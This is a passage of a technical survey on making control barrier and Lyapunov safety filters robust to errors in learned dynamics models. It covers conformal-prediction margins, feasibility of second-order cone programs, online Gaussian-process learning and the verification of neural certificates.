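Hsu and Tsukamoto use r as the margin in the robust barrier and Lyapunov conditions. If the new run's score is at most r, the proofs for a known error bound apply to that run. So with probability at least 1 − α, h(x(t)) ≥ e^(−γt) h(x(0)) for the whole run, and the Lyapunov guarantee is analogous. They also prove that if the error exceeds r by at most e and ‖∇h‖ is at most G, then h can fall below e^(−γt) h(x(0)) by at most eG/γ.

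They tested the Lyapunov version on a simulated inverted pendulum with a mass of 1 kg and a length of 1 m. Their model was a degree-five polynomial in the angle and angular velocity, fitted to data. For five-second runs and α = 0.1, one calibration set gave r = 0.196. They started 30 runs from random points where V = 1.3 and asked for a decay rate of 0.5. The controller with the margin kept V below the required exponential curve for all five seconds, and a controller without the margin did not. On the same pendulum, the cubic model of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues needed a margin of about 0.53, with a stricter choice of k.

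Three further simulations gave the same pattern. A car following another at a safe distance needed a margin of 0.102, and a cart balancing a pole needed 0.144. A car steering round an obstacle at a constant one metre per second needed 0.554, more than half its speed. The car avoided the obstacle when its neural barrier function was trained with this margin, while training without it led to collisions.

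The robust condition can be hard to satisfy exactly at every state, and no continuous controller satisfies the Lyapunov version near the target. Hsu and Tsukamoto therefore also analyse controllers that violate the condition by some amount. They collect a second set of runs under that controller, record the largest violation on each, and apply the same ranking rule with failure probability α′. If the result is v, then with probability at least 1 − α − α′

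V(x(t)) ≤ e^(−ct) V(x(0)) + v(1 − e^(−ct))/c

so the state approaches a neighbourhood of the target. The barrier version loses a similar term, which can make the lower limit on h negative. In that case it no longer guarantees safety.

These second runs use the controller that the engineer will deploy, but the runs that produced r may have used a different one. Hsu and Tsukamoto's theorem assumes that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. They allow different runs to use different inputs, so only the scores need to be exchangeable. This assumption can fail once r changes the controller.

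### The margin changes the runs

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues identify the problem as a circular dependency, in which the margin determines the controller, the controller determines the trajectories, and the trajectories determine the errors used to compute the margin. Their example uses a system introduced earlier, with model ẋ = u, true dynamics ẋ = −(1 + x)u and safe set x ≥ 0, so the model error is ε = −(2 + x)u.

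The calibration runs start uniformly between 0 and 1, last two seconds and use the constant input u = −0.3. The true state then grows:

x(t) = (1 + x(0)) e^(0.3t) − 1

The error, 0.3(2 + x), grows with x and is largest at the end of the run, so the score is

s = 0.3 (1 + (1 + x(0)) e^(0.6))

The scores are spread evenly between 0.85 and 1.39, and 90% of them are below 1.34. That value is the exact 90% point of the distribution, so more runs would not change it.

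Now let r = 1.34 and γ = 0.5, with −0.3 still the proposed input. The robust condition is u + 0.5x ≥ 1.34. The proposed input violates this condition at every starting state, so the filter replaces it with u = 1.34 − 0.5x. The real state then moves towards the edge of the safe set at a speed of at least 1.34. A run that starts at x = 1 leaves the set after 0.63 seconds, and runs that start closer to the edge leave sooner.

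| | Calibration runs | Runs with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Input at x = 0 | −0.3 | 1.34 |
| Velocity in the model at x = 0 | −0.3 | 1.34 |
| True velocity at x = 0 | 0.3 | −1.34 |
| Size of the error at x = 0 | 0.6 | 2.68 |
| Range of scores | 0.85 to 1.39 | 2.68 to 2.73 |
| Safe runs | all | none |

At the calibration policy's input of u = −0.3, the error from the model's wrong sign pushes the state away from the edge, so the danger did not appear during calibration. The score records only the size of the error, so the filter guards against an error of 1.34 towards the edge, which never occurred during calibration. It does this by applying a large positive input, which makes the error point towards the edge.

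With no margin, the filter would have been safe, since it would have used only inputs of zero or below. Recalibrating under the new controller makes things worse, because setting r = 2.73 gives scores between 5.5 and 6.7. At x = 0 the filter applies u = r and the error is 2r, so no positive margin can cover the error it causes.

A score that keeps the sign, the largest value of −⟨∇h, ε⟩ along each run, gives a margin of −0.63. The proposed input then satisfies the condition, and the filter leaves it unchanged. But the filter would also leave u = 0.5 unchanged, and that input would drive the system out of the safe set. This system needs data with positive inputs and a better model.

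The same circular dependence appears when the unknown part of the system is other people. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) considers a self-driving car whose plan depends on how uncertain it is about a pedestrian, while the pedestrian's behaviour depends on the car's plan. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes this effect as an endogenous distribution shift and seeks a safety margin that produces a stable distribution of runs.

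### A budget for the change of controller

The remedy of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues works in episodes. In episode j, the engineer runs the controller with margin r_j, collects new calibration runs and computes the ranked score q_j, which is valid for the current controller. If switching to the next controller can raise the score of a run from any given starting state by at most M, then q_j + M is valid for the next controller, because any run that scored at most q_j scores at most q_j + M after the switch. This step comes from adversarially robust conformal prediction (Gendler et al., 2022).

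M depends on the new controller, which depends on the new margin. To break the circle, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that changing the margin by some amount changes every run's score by at most κ times that amount. The next margin must then satisfy

r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + κ |r_{j+1} − r_j|

When κ < 1, the smallest solution is

r_{j+1} = (q_j − κr_j)/(1 − κ) if q_j ≥ r_j

r_{j+1} = (q_j + κr_j)/(1 + κ) if q_j < r_j

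With κ = 0.3 and q_j = 2.3, a current margin of 2.75 gives a next margin of 2.40, and a current margin of 2.0 gives 2.43. Both results are above 2.3 because changing the controller may cause larger errors.

If κ is 1 or more, raising the margin may raise the scores by at least as much, in which case a margin r_j below q_j can never reach it. In the example with the wrong sign, scores change at least twice as fast as r for margins above 1, so κ is at least 2. The condition then has no solution, which is correct for that system.

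The convergence guarantee assumes κ < 1/3. The target r* is the margin equal to the 90% quantile of the scores it produces. Each episode multiplies the distance from r* by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), up to errors in estimating the quantile. For κ = 0.3 this factor is 6/7. If the estimation error is at most C, the margin ends up within C/(1 − 3κ) of r*, which is 10C for κ = 0.3. Every episode after the first has its guarantee whether or not the margins converge. Runs in the first episode have no guarantee unless the engineer already knows that the starting margin is large enough.

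The guarantee also holds only for each episode separately. Over 20 episodes with δ = 0.05, the failure probabilities add up to 1, so the union bound gives no guarantee that all 20 hold together. For all 20 to hold with 95% confidence, the union bound requires δ = 0.0025, and their formula for k then needs at least 300 runs per episode.

The constant κ is the product of two others. L_U limits how much the controller's input changes per unit of margin, and β_T limits how much a run's score changes per unit change in the controller:

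β_T = L_εu + (L_εx + L_εu L_π)(L_u/Λ)(e^(ΛT) − 1), with Λ = L_x + L_u L_π

Here L_x and L_u are Lipschitz constants of the true dynamics in the state and the input, L_εx and L_εu are those of the model error, and L_π is that of the controller. The method therefore again needs the constants that conformal prediction had avoided, and β_T grows exponentially with the length of the run. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that β_T can be conservative for long runs, and suggest estimating it from calibration data, which lowers the confidence somewhat.

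### Results in simulation

In their maze, the model error rotates the robot's velocity by up to 32 degrees near the obstacles. Each of the 20 episodes uses 200 calibration runs and 500 evaluation runs, all 12 seconds long, with κ = 0.3 and a coverage target of 0.9. Coverage is the fraction of evaluation runs whose score is at most the margin.

| Method | Final margin | Coverage | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
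| No margin | 0 | 0 | 26.2% |
| Calibrate once and keep r = q₀ | 2.246 | 0.668 | 100% |
| Recalibrate each episode and set r = q | 2.336 | 0.872 | 100% |
| Recalibrate with the shift budget | 2.380 | 0.998 | 100% |

Only the method with the budget reached the target coverage. The final margins differ by just 6%, so the scores must be tightly bunched, and a small error in the margin greatly reduces coverage. All three margins still kept every run safe, which is possible because a run can exceed the bound far from any obstacle, or with an error that points along an obstacle instead of into it. The maze therefore supports the claim that the budget keeps the bound valid. The one-dimensional example, unlike the maze, shows that ignoring the shift can cause a collision.

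The experiment sets κ = 0.3, but the formula for β_T cannot produce this value. The task controller alone has a gain of 0.6, so e^(ΛT) is at least e^(7.2), or about 1,340. With the errors recorded in the maze, κ would then be in the hundreds. The true sensitivity may well be far smaller than this worst case, and the coverage of 0.998 is consistent with that, but the guarantee in the maze depends on 0.3 being a correct bound.

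In the pendulum simulation, all three methods stabilised every run and ended with margins between 0.527 and 0.528. Changing the margin hardly changed the errors in this simulation. The experiment used κ = 0.8, which is larger than the convergence theorem allows, but the margin still converged.

In a simulation of a quadcopter flying between columns, larger margins led to larger model errors, as in the one-dimensional example, but for a different reason. They made the quadcopter too cautious. The filter kept blocking its way, so it braked hard, and the model ignores the damping that matters during braking. With a margin of 2, the quadcopter tried to fly around the whole obstacle course. Calibrating once gave a margin of 0.671, and the quadcopter got stuck between the columns. The repeated updates settled on a margin that let it through safely.

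### Weighted and adaptive variants

Other variants of conformal prediction deal with a change of distribution without using the dynamics. Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to the calibration runs that resemble the new one. Hsu and Tsukamoto suggest it for cases where exchangeability fails, and state the price. Let W be the sum of the weights, each between 0 and 1. The guaranteed coverage drops from 1 − α to

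1 − α − Σ (w_i/(W + 1)) d_i

where d_i measures how much the joint distribution of the scores changes when run i and the new run swap places. It is zero for exchangeable runs and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

In the one-dimensional example, the scores before and after deployment do not overlap, so every d_i is 1 and the loss in coverage is W/(W + 1). At α = 0.1, the bound is infinite if W/(W + 1) is below 0.9. Otherwise the guaranteed coverage is zero.

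If the engineer knows how much more likely each run is under the new controller than under the old one, weighting the runs by this density ratio restores the full marginal coverage. The ratio is hard to estimate, especially in high-dimensional spaces, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) attributes the limited practical use of such methods to this difficulty. Safety filters add another problem because they are deterministic. Where the old and new filters choose different inputs at the same state, a run that is possible under one is impossible under the other, so the ratio is zero or undefined. *Conformal Policy Control* avoids estimating the ratio by starting from a policy known to be safe and using the ratio itself as the tuning parameter, which limits how far the new policy can move from the safe one.

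Adaptive conformal prediction, introduced by Gibbs and Candès (2021), raises the bound after each miss and lowers it slightly after each success. This works for any sequence of distributions, but *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the guarantee of one recent method of this kind covers only the long-run average of misses. A 10% average allows a robot to crash in each of its first ten runs if it succeeds in enough later ones. In the one-dimensional example, every run misses, so the bound rises until it is infinite and the filter has no solution.

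Distributionally robust conformal prediction is valid for every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration distribution. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that the engineer must know that distance exactly. Their budget accounts for one specific cause of shift, using Lipschitz constants to bound how far the scores can move.

### Runs versus states

A bound that holds at every state and input does not depend on the controller, so it remains true if the engineer changes γ, adds an obstacle or replaces the task controller. A conformal bound applies to runs of one controller from one distribution of starting states, so any of these changes requires new calibration runs or a shift budget.

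The probability 1 − α is also an average over starting states. In the one-dimensional calibration data, the 10% of runs that exceed r = 1.34 are exactly those that start above x = 0.9, so a system that always starts there exceeds the bound on every run.

For the same reason, a conformal bound can be valid without covering a known defect. Suppose 5% of the cart's runs cross the worn patch of belt from the earlier example, and the model is exact everywhere else. With k = 181, the bound r is almost certainly zero, because about ten of the 200 calibration runs cross the patch and the rule discards the 19 largest scores. The resulting filter has no margin, yet it satisfies the 90% guarantee. With k = 196, there is a 97% chance that r comes from a run that crossed the patch.

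The guarantee also ends at time T, which is five seconds in the pendulum results. Chaining several such guarantees does not work, because the second interval starts where the first ended, not at a state drawn from the original distribution of starting states. A conformal bound therefore limits the probability that a run of length T leaves a set, but it cannot show that the set is forward invariant.

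Because r is a single number for the whole run, a large error in one region of the state space widens the margin everywhere. Dividing the error by a scale σ(x) before taking the maximum fixes this. The ranking rule then gives a number q, and the error bound is qσ(x). With the standard deviation of a Gaussian process as the scale, the bound is tight near the data and wide elsewhere, and its validity does not depend on the kernel or on B. The bound still holds only for runs like those in the calibration set.

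## Enforcing the robust condition at run time

The kind of optimisation problem a safety filter must solve depends on the error bound. If the bound depends only on the state, the problem is a quadratic program, as it is for an exact model. If the bound also grows with the input, the problem usually becomes a second-order cone program (SOCP), which can lack a solution even when the input is unlimited.

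### When the error bound depends only on the state

Write the learned model as f̂(x, u) = f̂₀(x) + ĝ(x)u and group the terms of the barrier condition:

v(x) = ⟨∇h, f̂₀⟩ + γh and w(x) = ĝᵀ∇h

The vector w holds the predicted effect of each input on ḣ. With an error bound r(x), the robust condition is

v + wᵀu ≥ ‖∇h‖ r(x)

The margin does not involve u, so the filter still solves a quadratic program. With one constraint and no input limits, the solution has a closed form:

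u = u_nom + w · max(0, ‖∇h‖r − v − wᵀu_nom) / ‖w‖²

An error bound r(x) that depends only on the state suits errors that don't depend on the input, such as an uncertain belt speed. It is a poor fit for a car of unknown mass, because the error in the car's acceleration is proportional to the braking force. The bound would have to cover the error at full braking even while the car coasts.

### When the effect of the input is uncertain

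For a single control-affine system, the barrier condition allows a half-space of inputs. The robust condition allows only the inputs that lie in the half-spaces of all systems in the uncertainty set, so the allowed set is always convex. If each input j has its own limit e_j on the error in its effect on ḣ, the margin contains the sum of e_j|u_j|. The allowed set then has flat sides, and the filter can still use a quadratic program with one extra variable per input. If the possible errors form a ball or an ellipsoid, the sides are curved.

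A Gaussian process gives an ellipsoid. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, learn the projected error ⟨∇h, ε⟩ with the separate kernels for drift and input gain described earlier. They add the predicted mean, which is linear in u, to v and w. Let [1; u] be the vector u with a 1 placed on top. The data determine a positive definite matrix Σ(x) such that

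σ²(x, u) = [1; u]ᵀ Σ(x) [1; u]

Let G be a square root of this matrix, so that Σ = GᵀG. Then σ(x, u) = ‖G(x)[1; u]‖. Splitting G into its first column G₀ and the remaining columns G₁ turns the robust condition into

β‖G₀ + G₁u‖ ≤ v + wᵀu

where β is the factor of the confidence tube. A second-order cone is the set of pairs (y, t) with ‖y‖ ≤ t. Both sides of the condition are built from expressions linear in u, so the condition requires such a pair to lie in a cone. The objective takes the same form if the filter minimises a number t subject to ‖u − u_nom‖ ≤ t. The result is an SOCP, which is convex, and standard solvers handle it quickly.

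Long and colleagues reach an SOCP without a Gaussian process. They assume that the matrix [f̂₀ ĝ] is wrong by at most e_F in spectral norm, so the model error is at most e_F‖[1; u]‖ and grows with the input. With h again standing for the estimated barrier function, and e and e′ for the bounds on the errors in h and its gradient, the condition becomes

v + wᵀu − γe ≥ e′‖f̂₀ + ĝu‖ + e_F(‖∇h‖ + e′)‖[1; u]‖

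A single cone constraint cannot contain two norms, so the filter adds two variables, requires each to be at least as large as a different term on the right-hand side, and replaces that side with their sum. The condition is somewhat stricter than necessary because it takes the worst case of each error product separately.

They also give a probabilistic version, which requires the mean of ḣ + γh to exceed √(p/(1 − p)) standard deviations, where p is the desired probability of satisfying the condition at a single state. This factor is 2 for p = 0.8 and about 10 for p = 0.99. If ḣ + γh were Gaussian, a factor of 2.3 would be enough for p = 0.99, but the product of an uncertain gradient and uncertain dynamics is not Gaussian. The larger factor holds for any distribution.

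Long and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated wheeled robot that followed paths through ten environments, with ten runs in each. The robot estimated the barrier functions of unknown obstacles from noisy laser scanner data. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

| Scanner noise | No margin | p = 0.2 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.8 | Worst-case version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 82 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
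| 0.02 | 65 | 92 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 37 | 72 | 89 | 96 | 100 |

The filter without a margin fails more often as scanner noise increases, although the dynamics model is the same in every row, so the experiment is better evidence about uncertain barrier functions than about uncertain dynamics. The worst-case version uses error bounds of 3.89 standard deviations of the predictions of a neural network with randomly disabled neurons. There is no proof that the true error stays inside these bounds, so they are not strictly worst-case. With a margin, the robot follows the path somewhat less accurately. In one environment where every method succeeded, the distance between the reference path and the robot's path was 0.395 without a margin, 0.483 for p = 0.8 and 0.572 for the worst-case version. The average solve time was 8.6 milliseconds for the quadratic program, 10.9 for the probabilistic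 SOCP and 12.2 for the worst-case SOCP.

### When no input satisfies the condition

Suppose the model predicts ḣ + γh = −2 + u, the constant term may be wrong by 0.5, and the effect of each unit of input may be wrong by e. The robust condition is

−2 + u ≥ 0.5 + e|u|

With e = 0, an input of 2.5 is enough. With e = 0.2, the condition becomes 0.8u ≥ 2.5, so the input must be at least 3.125, and with e = 0.9 it must be at least 25. With e = 1, no input works, because each extra unit of input adds as much possible error as predicted benefit. A motor with an input limit of 10 can meet the condition only up to e = 0.75.

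An ordinary barrier constraint without input limits has a solution whenever w is not zero. Castañeda and colleagues work out when the SOCP has one. Their main test uses λ†, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix

β²G₁ᵀG₁ − wwᵀ

If λ† is negative, there is a direction d in which the predicted effect of the input exceeds the uncertainty in that effect, |wᵀd| > β‖G₁d‖. A large enough input in that direction satisfies the condition. In the numerical example, λ† = e² − 1, which is negative exactly when e < 1.

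The filter has a solution as long as the effect of one input direction is understood well enough. Suppose a car can brake or steer away from an obstacle, with w = (1, 1), and the uncertainty β‖G₁d‖ is 0.5 for braking and 3 for steering, so steering might even turn the car towards the obstacle. λ† is still about −0.86, so the filter has a solution, which relies mainly on the brake. The engineer therefore does not need data that excite every input, which would be dangerous to collect.

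The filter may still have a solution when λ† is positive. To see why, exchange the order of the best input and the worst model, which convexity permits here. Apart from borderline cases, the SOCP has no solution exactly when the tube contains a system for which the input has no effect on h and the drift violates the barrier condition. When λ† is negative, the input affects h for every system in the tube. If the tube does contain systems for which the input has no effect on h, they must all satisfy the condition without help from the input. This typically happens well inside the safe set, where γh is large.

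This analysis assumes unlimited inputs. At e = 0.9 the test gives λ† = −0.19, which indicates that a solution exists, but that solution may require an input larger than any motor can deliver.

Castañeda and colleagues simulated adaptive cruise control. A car has a target speed of 24 metres per second and must keep a time gap of 1.8 seconds behind another car that drives at 14. The model has half the true mass and half the true rolling resistance, so it predicts the deceleration from rolling resistance correctly but overestimates the effect of the input by a factor of two. A filter that treated this model as exact violated the time gap after about seven seconds. With the Gaussian process, they ran the car repeatedly, stopped each run when the SOCP had no solution, and added the data to the Gaussian process. After seven runs and 189 data points, the SOCP had a solution throughout, and the filter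 performed almost as well as one that used the true dynamics. Each solution took 7.4 ± 4.2 milliseconds.

In every unsuccessful run, the filter's SOCP became infeasible before the car became unsafe, so infeasibility was a usable warning. A car on the road can't simply stop at that point, as a simulation can.

The value of β is also a problem. The formula in the paper's theorem contains the term 300κ ln³((N + 1)/δ), where κ is the information gain. For N = 189 and δ = 0.05, β exceeds 400 once κ reaches 1. With this value, a single-input filter would need an estimate of the braking effect whose standard deviation is at most 1/400 of the effect's size. The paper does not state the value of β used in the simulation. The tighter tubes described earlier would make the condition far easier to meet.

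### Relaxing a constraint or switching to a backup controller

The cruise-control filter has a Lyapunov constraint for reaching 24 metres per second and a barrier constraint for the time gap. Behind a slower car these conflict, so the filter relaxes the Lyapunov constraint with a penalised slack variable, as Nguyen and Sreenath's program does, and the car stays below its target speed. The barrier constraint has no slack variable, because violating it at the edge of the safe set can let the state leave the set.

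One kind of slack in the barrier condition is harmless. In Gutierrez and Hoagg (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling*, the slack variable multiplies h itself, so the condition is

v + wᵀu + δh ≥ (margin)

This raises the decay rate from γ to γ + δ and has no effect at the edge, where h is zero. With a penalty ηδ² in the objective, a filter without input limits still has a closed-form solution:

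u = u_nom + w · max(0, margin − v − wᵀu_nom) / (‖w‖² + h²/η)

The denominator is zero only if the input has no effect on h at the edge, a case Gutierrez and Hoagg rule out by assumption. The drawback is that the state may approach the edge faster than the designer intended.

When the barrier constraint has no solution, a common remedy is to switch to a backup controller, such as full braking. The designer must first prove that, starting from the state where the switch happens, the backup controller keeps every system in the uncertainty set safe. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* that most methods assume such a controller exists. Nobody can supply one without knowing how the robot responds to its inputs.

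### Collecting data before the solution disappears

A filter is pointwise feasible if it has a solution at the current state, and recursively feasible if it also has one at every later state of the run. Pointwise feasibility can disappear quickly, because the data are collected while the task controller is running. A car that accelerates towards its target speed produces plenty of data about accelerating and none about braking. When the car in front gets close, the car needs to brake, but the effect of braking is too uncertain for the filter to have a solution.

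The same group proposed a remedy in *Recursively Feasible Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2022). Their controller computes λ† at every step and uses the SOCP as usual while λ† lies below a small negative threshold. When λ† rises to the threshold, the controller applies an input along the direction d of the corresponding eigenvector, with the sign that raises h, and adds the resulting measurement to the data. This input still satisfies the robust condition because λ† is negative. The measurement reduces the uncertainty in the direction that the filter will need, which pushes λ† back down. The controller also records ordinary measurements at regular intervals.

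They tried this on the cruise-control problem with no initial data, starting at 20 metres per second and 100 metres behind the other car. The car occasionally tapped its brakes while it was still far from the other car, and never violated the time gap. A second version, which recorded data only at regular intervals, lost feasibility and became unsafe. A third version, which began with data on braking, stayed safe without any test braking.

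They also simulated a vehicle with four state variables and two inputs, yaw rate and acceleration, that had to drive between targets around an obstacle of radius 3. The true vehicle moved at twice the modelled speed, turned 1.5 times as fast as modelled, and was subject to drag and slopes that the model left out. The filter with online data kept the vehicle safe, while the filter that treated the model as exact did not.

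The theorem behind the method guarantees that the safe set is forward invariant with probability at least 1 − δ, for as long as the trajectory exists. It uses a tube valid at all times, so adding data does not weaken the guarantee. The assumptions are fairly strong. The theorem requires λ† to be negative at the start and the input to affect h at every state. It also assumes no input limits, although the simulated vehicle had them.

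### Exploring after the filter has failed

Capone and colleagues do not require λ† to be negative at the start, so their method can begin with no data and a model that predicts zero everywhere. It relies instead on a margin θ > 0, chosen so that at every state some allowed input achieves ḣ ≥ −γh + θ on the true system.

The filter requires the lower end of the tube for ḣ to be at least −γh + θ/2. While the filter has a solution, h cannot fall below θ/(2γ), so the state keeps a margin from the edge of the safe set. When the filter has no solution, the controller applies the input that maximizes the upper end of the tube. It holds that input for one sampling interval Δt, measures ẋ, updates the Gaussian process and tries the filter again. Bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose between options with unknown rewards, use the same optimistic rule.

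The first exploratory input may well be dangerous. In the earlier system ẋ = −(1 + x)u, with safe set x ≥ 0 and |u| ≤ 1, a model with no data gives u = 1 and u = −1 the same upper bound. Suppose the controller tries u = 1 at x = 0.5. The state moves towards the edge of the safe set at a speed of 1.5 and covers 0.015 in a 0.01-second interval. After this measurement, u = −1 has the highest upper bound, and it moves the state away from the edge. After the second measurement, the filter has a solution.

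The number of exploratory measurements is limited for the following reason. Some input truly achieves −γh + θ, so the upper end of the tube at the chosen input is at least that high. The lower end is below −γh + θ/2, or the filter would have had a solution. The tube is therefore at least θ/2 wide at every input the controller explores, and a Gaussian process cannot remain that uncertain through many measurements. The number N of measurements is at most about

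32β²L_h²I / (θ² ln(1 + 1/s²))

where I is the information gain summed over the outputs and s is the noise level. If the state moves at speed at most S, then h falls by at most L_h S per second, and all the exploration has to fit within the reserve:

Δt ≤ θ / (2γL_h S N)

The published theorem has a similar expression, but its inequality is reversed, so it gives a minimum sampling time. According to the accompanying explanation, however, the sampling frequency should be high, which agrees with the argument above.

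The limit on Δt shrinks roughly with the cube of θ, because a smaller θ both reduces the reserve and increases N. Take γ = L_h = 1, S = 2, β = 2, I = 5 and s = 0.01. With θ = 1, N is about 70 and Δt can be 3.6 milliseconds. With θ = 0.2, N is about 1,700 and Δt must be below 29 microseconds, or about 35,000 measurements of ẋ per second. In practice I and β grow with the data, so the true requirement is stricter. The theorem is therefore more useful as a proof that fast enough sampling works than as a way to choose a sampling rate. The two-measurement example suggests that far fewer samples often suffice, and Capone and colleagues report that the method kept simulated cruise-control and quadcopter systems safe with no initial data.

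### Keeping the Gaussian process fast

Both online methods add data as the robot runs, and each new measurement slows later predictions. Gutierrez and Hoagg keep exactly p measurements in the model at all times. Some cover the region around the current state, and the rest preserve what the model has learned elsewhere. When a new measurement arrives, the algorithm moves the local measurement with the least weight in the current prediction to the second group. It then deletes that group's most redundant measurement, the one most correlated with all the others.

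Recomputing the model from scratch takes on the order of p³ operations because it involves inverting a p × p matrix. The update formulas adjust the existing inverse instead, which takes on the order of p² operations. For p = 500, that is on the order of 250,000 operations instead of 125 million.

Deleting data is harmless only if the error bound still holds afterwards. Gutierrez and Hoagg use the deterministic tube for bounded noise. This tube holds for any set of genuine measurements, so it remains valid whichever ones are deleted, though it may widen where they lay. To avoid jumps in the input, the filter blends smoothly from each model to the next over one sampling interval. It blends the error bounds in the same proportions, so the blended bound is also valid.

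The method assumes that the engineer knows the effect of the input exactly and that only the drift is uncertain, so the error bound depends on the state alone and the filter is a quadratic program. Gutierrez and Hoagg demonstrate it on a pendulum and a wheeled robot. A car of unknown mass would need the cone constraint. Their fast updates could also provide data for that constraint, but the closed-form solution would no longer apply.

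### Between control steps

A digital controller computes an input and holds it for Δt seconds. The robust condition holds when the input is computed, but it may fail as the state moves during the hold. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of ḣ + γh with respect to the state, for the true system with the input fixed. If the state moves at speed at most S, then ḣ + γh changes by at most LSΔt before the next step. Adding LSΔt to the margin therefore keeps the barrier condition true throughout the interval. Holding the input constant also ensures that the trajectory exists even if the filter's output jumps from one step to the next.

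For the cart on the moving belt, with h = 1 − x², γ = 1 and a belt speed between 0.3 and 0.7 metres per second, L is at most 5.4 and S at most 1.7. The extra margin is about 9.2Δt. At the right-hand edge the filter must then choose

u ≤ −0.7 − 4.6Δt

At 100 steps per second, the limit is about −0.75. The motor cannot go below −1, so the filter has no solution at the edge if the interval exceeds 65 milliseconds.

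Much of this margin is unnecessary because the constants allow for the cart driving outwards at full speed, which the filter would never permit at the edge. For inputs near −0.75 and positions close to the edge, the extra margin needed is less than a tenth as large. But this smaller margin depends on the input, so the engineer has to include it in the cone constraint or accept the larger constant.

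Solving time adds to the interval because the motor receives each input only after the solver finishes. With the larger constants, the 7.4 milliseconds that Castañeda and colleagues measured for their SOCP would add about 0.07 to the cart's margin, compared with 0.4 for the uncertain belt speed. Their theorems assume the filter acts continuously, so running it on a digital controller requires adding the sampling margin separately.

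## Training and verifying a certificate against the whole uncertainty set

A safety filter relies on a barrier function for which, at every state in the safe set, some allowed input satisfies the robust condition. An engineer can write one down for a cart on a belt. For a robot with six state variables and limited motors, a common approach is to train a neural network as h or V, often with a second network as the controller, and then prove offline that the certificate and controller together satisfy the robust condition.

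### The training loop

Suppose V and the controller π are networks, and the engineer has a model f̂ with an error bound r(x). The robust Lyapunov condition at a state x is F(x) ≤ 0, where

F(x) = ⟨∇V(x), f̂(x, π(x))⟩ + cV(x) + ‖∇V(x)‖ r(x)

Training adjusts both networks to reduce the average of max(0, F(x) + s) over sampled states, where s is a small positive slack. Another term penalises states where V is not positive. For a barrier function h, the signs reverse, and an extra term penalises unsafe states where h is not negative.

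A verifier then searches the whole region for a state where F(x) > 0. The engineer adds any such counterexample to the training data and trains again. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no counterexample exists.

Zhou and colleagues run this loop on their learned models. They initialise the controller with a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a linear controller computed from the equations linearised at the target. Their printed loss omits the robustness margin β. It penalises a state only if V rises there under the model, whereas their verifier requires V to fall faster than β. A counterexample where V falls too slowly therefore adds nothing to that term of the loss, so retraining on it does not directly correct the fault. The loop still succeeded on their three test systems, but they acknowledge that it may never find a valid V.

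*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* includes the full margin in the loss but trains on a fixed set of states, without adding counterexamples. If violations remain, the designer tunes the training parameters, typically starting with a large slack s and reducing it gradually. Training starts from an LQR solution because starting from random weights often fails for systems with many state variables.

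### What a low training loss leaves open

The loss is an average over finitely many states, so an average of 0.0001 over 10,000 states can include a violation of 1 at one of them. Even a loss of exactly zero shows only that the condition holds at the sampled states, which are the states the networks were trained to fit.

A fresh random sample gives a fairer estimate of how often the condition fails, but a proof also needs a bound on how much F can change between samples, as with held-out residuals.

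### A grid and a Lipschitz constant

If F has Lipschitz constant K_F and every state lies within τ of a grid point, then F ≤ −K_F τ at every grid point implies F ≤ 0 everywhere. Berkenkamp and co-authors used this idea in 2017 to certify regions of attraction for Gaussian process models. In discrete time, with μ(x, π(x)) as the predicted next state, the test at each grid point is

V(μ(x, π(x))) + L_V r(x) − V(x) < −L_Δ τ

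L_Δ = L_V (L_f (1 + L_π) + 1)

where L_V, L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants of V, the true dynamics and the controller. If every grid point passes, V decreases on the true system throughout the region, with the probability that the confidence tube holds.

The slack L_Δ τ can make the decrease test fail near the target, even when the model has no error. With L_V = L_f = 1, L_π = 2 and τ = 0.01, the slack is 0.04. If V = ‖x‖ and the model predicts a 10% decrease in V per step, the test fails within 0.4 of the target. A finer grid near the target shrinks this region.

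Checking these grid points only requires evaluating the model, whereas the samples in the nearest-sample error bound are measurements of the real system. For τ = 0.01 on [−1, 1]ⁿ, checking a billion points per second takes under two seconds for four state variables, two and a half days for six and about 1,300 years for eight.

### SMT solvers

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver determines whether any values of the variables make a logical formula true. The engineer uses it to search for a state that violates the condition, and the answer "unsatisfiable" proves that none exists. Zhou and colleagues use the solver dReal, which can handle functions such as tanh and sine. dReal allows a numerical tolerance when it reports a counterexample, so the state may only come close to violating the condition. The tolerance can lead to an extra round of training but does not invalidate a proof.

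Zhou and colleagues ask dReal for a state outside a small ball around the target where

V(x) ≤ 0 or ⟨∇V(x), f̂(x, π(x))⟩ ≥ −β, with β > M r

M is an upper bound on ‖∇V‖ over the region, and dReal can also check this bound. β depends on M, which changes during training, so β is recomputed in each round. The loss includes a penalty on ‖∇V‖ to keep β small.

The test systems have two state variables each, and V has only six hidden neurons. The verification domain is a disc of radius 1.2 for the oscillator, 0.8 for the path-following unicycle and 4 for the pendulum. The certified region is a sublevel set of V inside the disc. In the plots, it is larger than the region obtained for an LQR controller, and for the oscillator it is comparable with the region found using the true equations. The paper doesn't give areas.

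For the unicycle, the error bound is about 0.022 and M is 4.43, which gives β = 0.1. The pendulum has a larger error bound, 0.038, but M is only 0.51, so β = 0.02.

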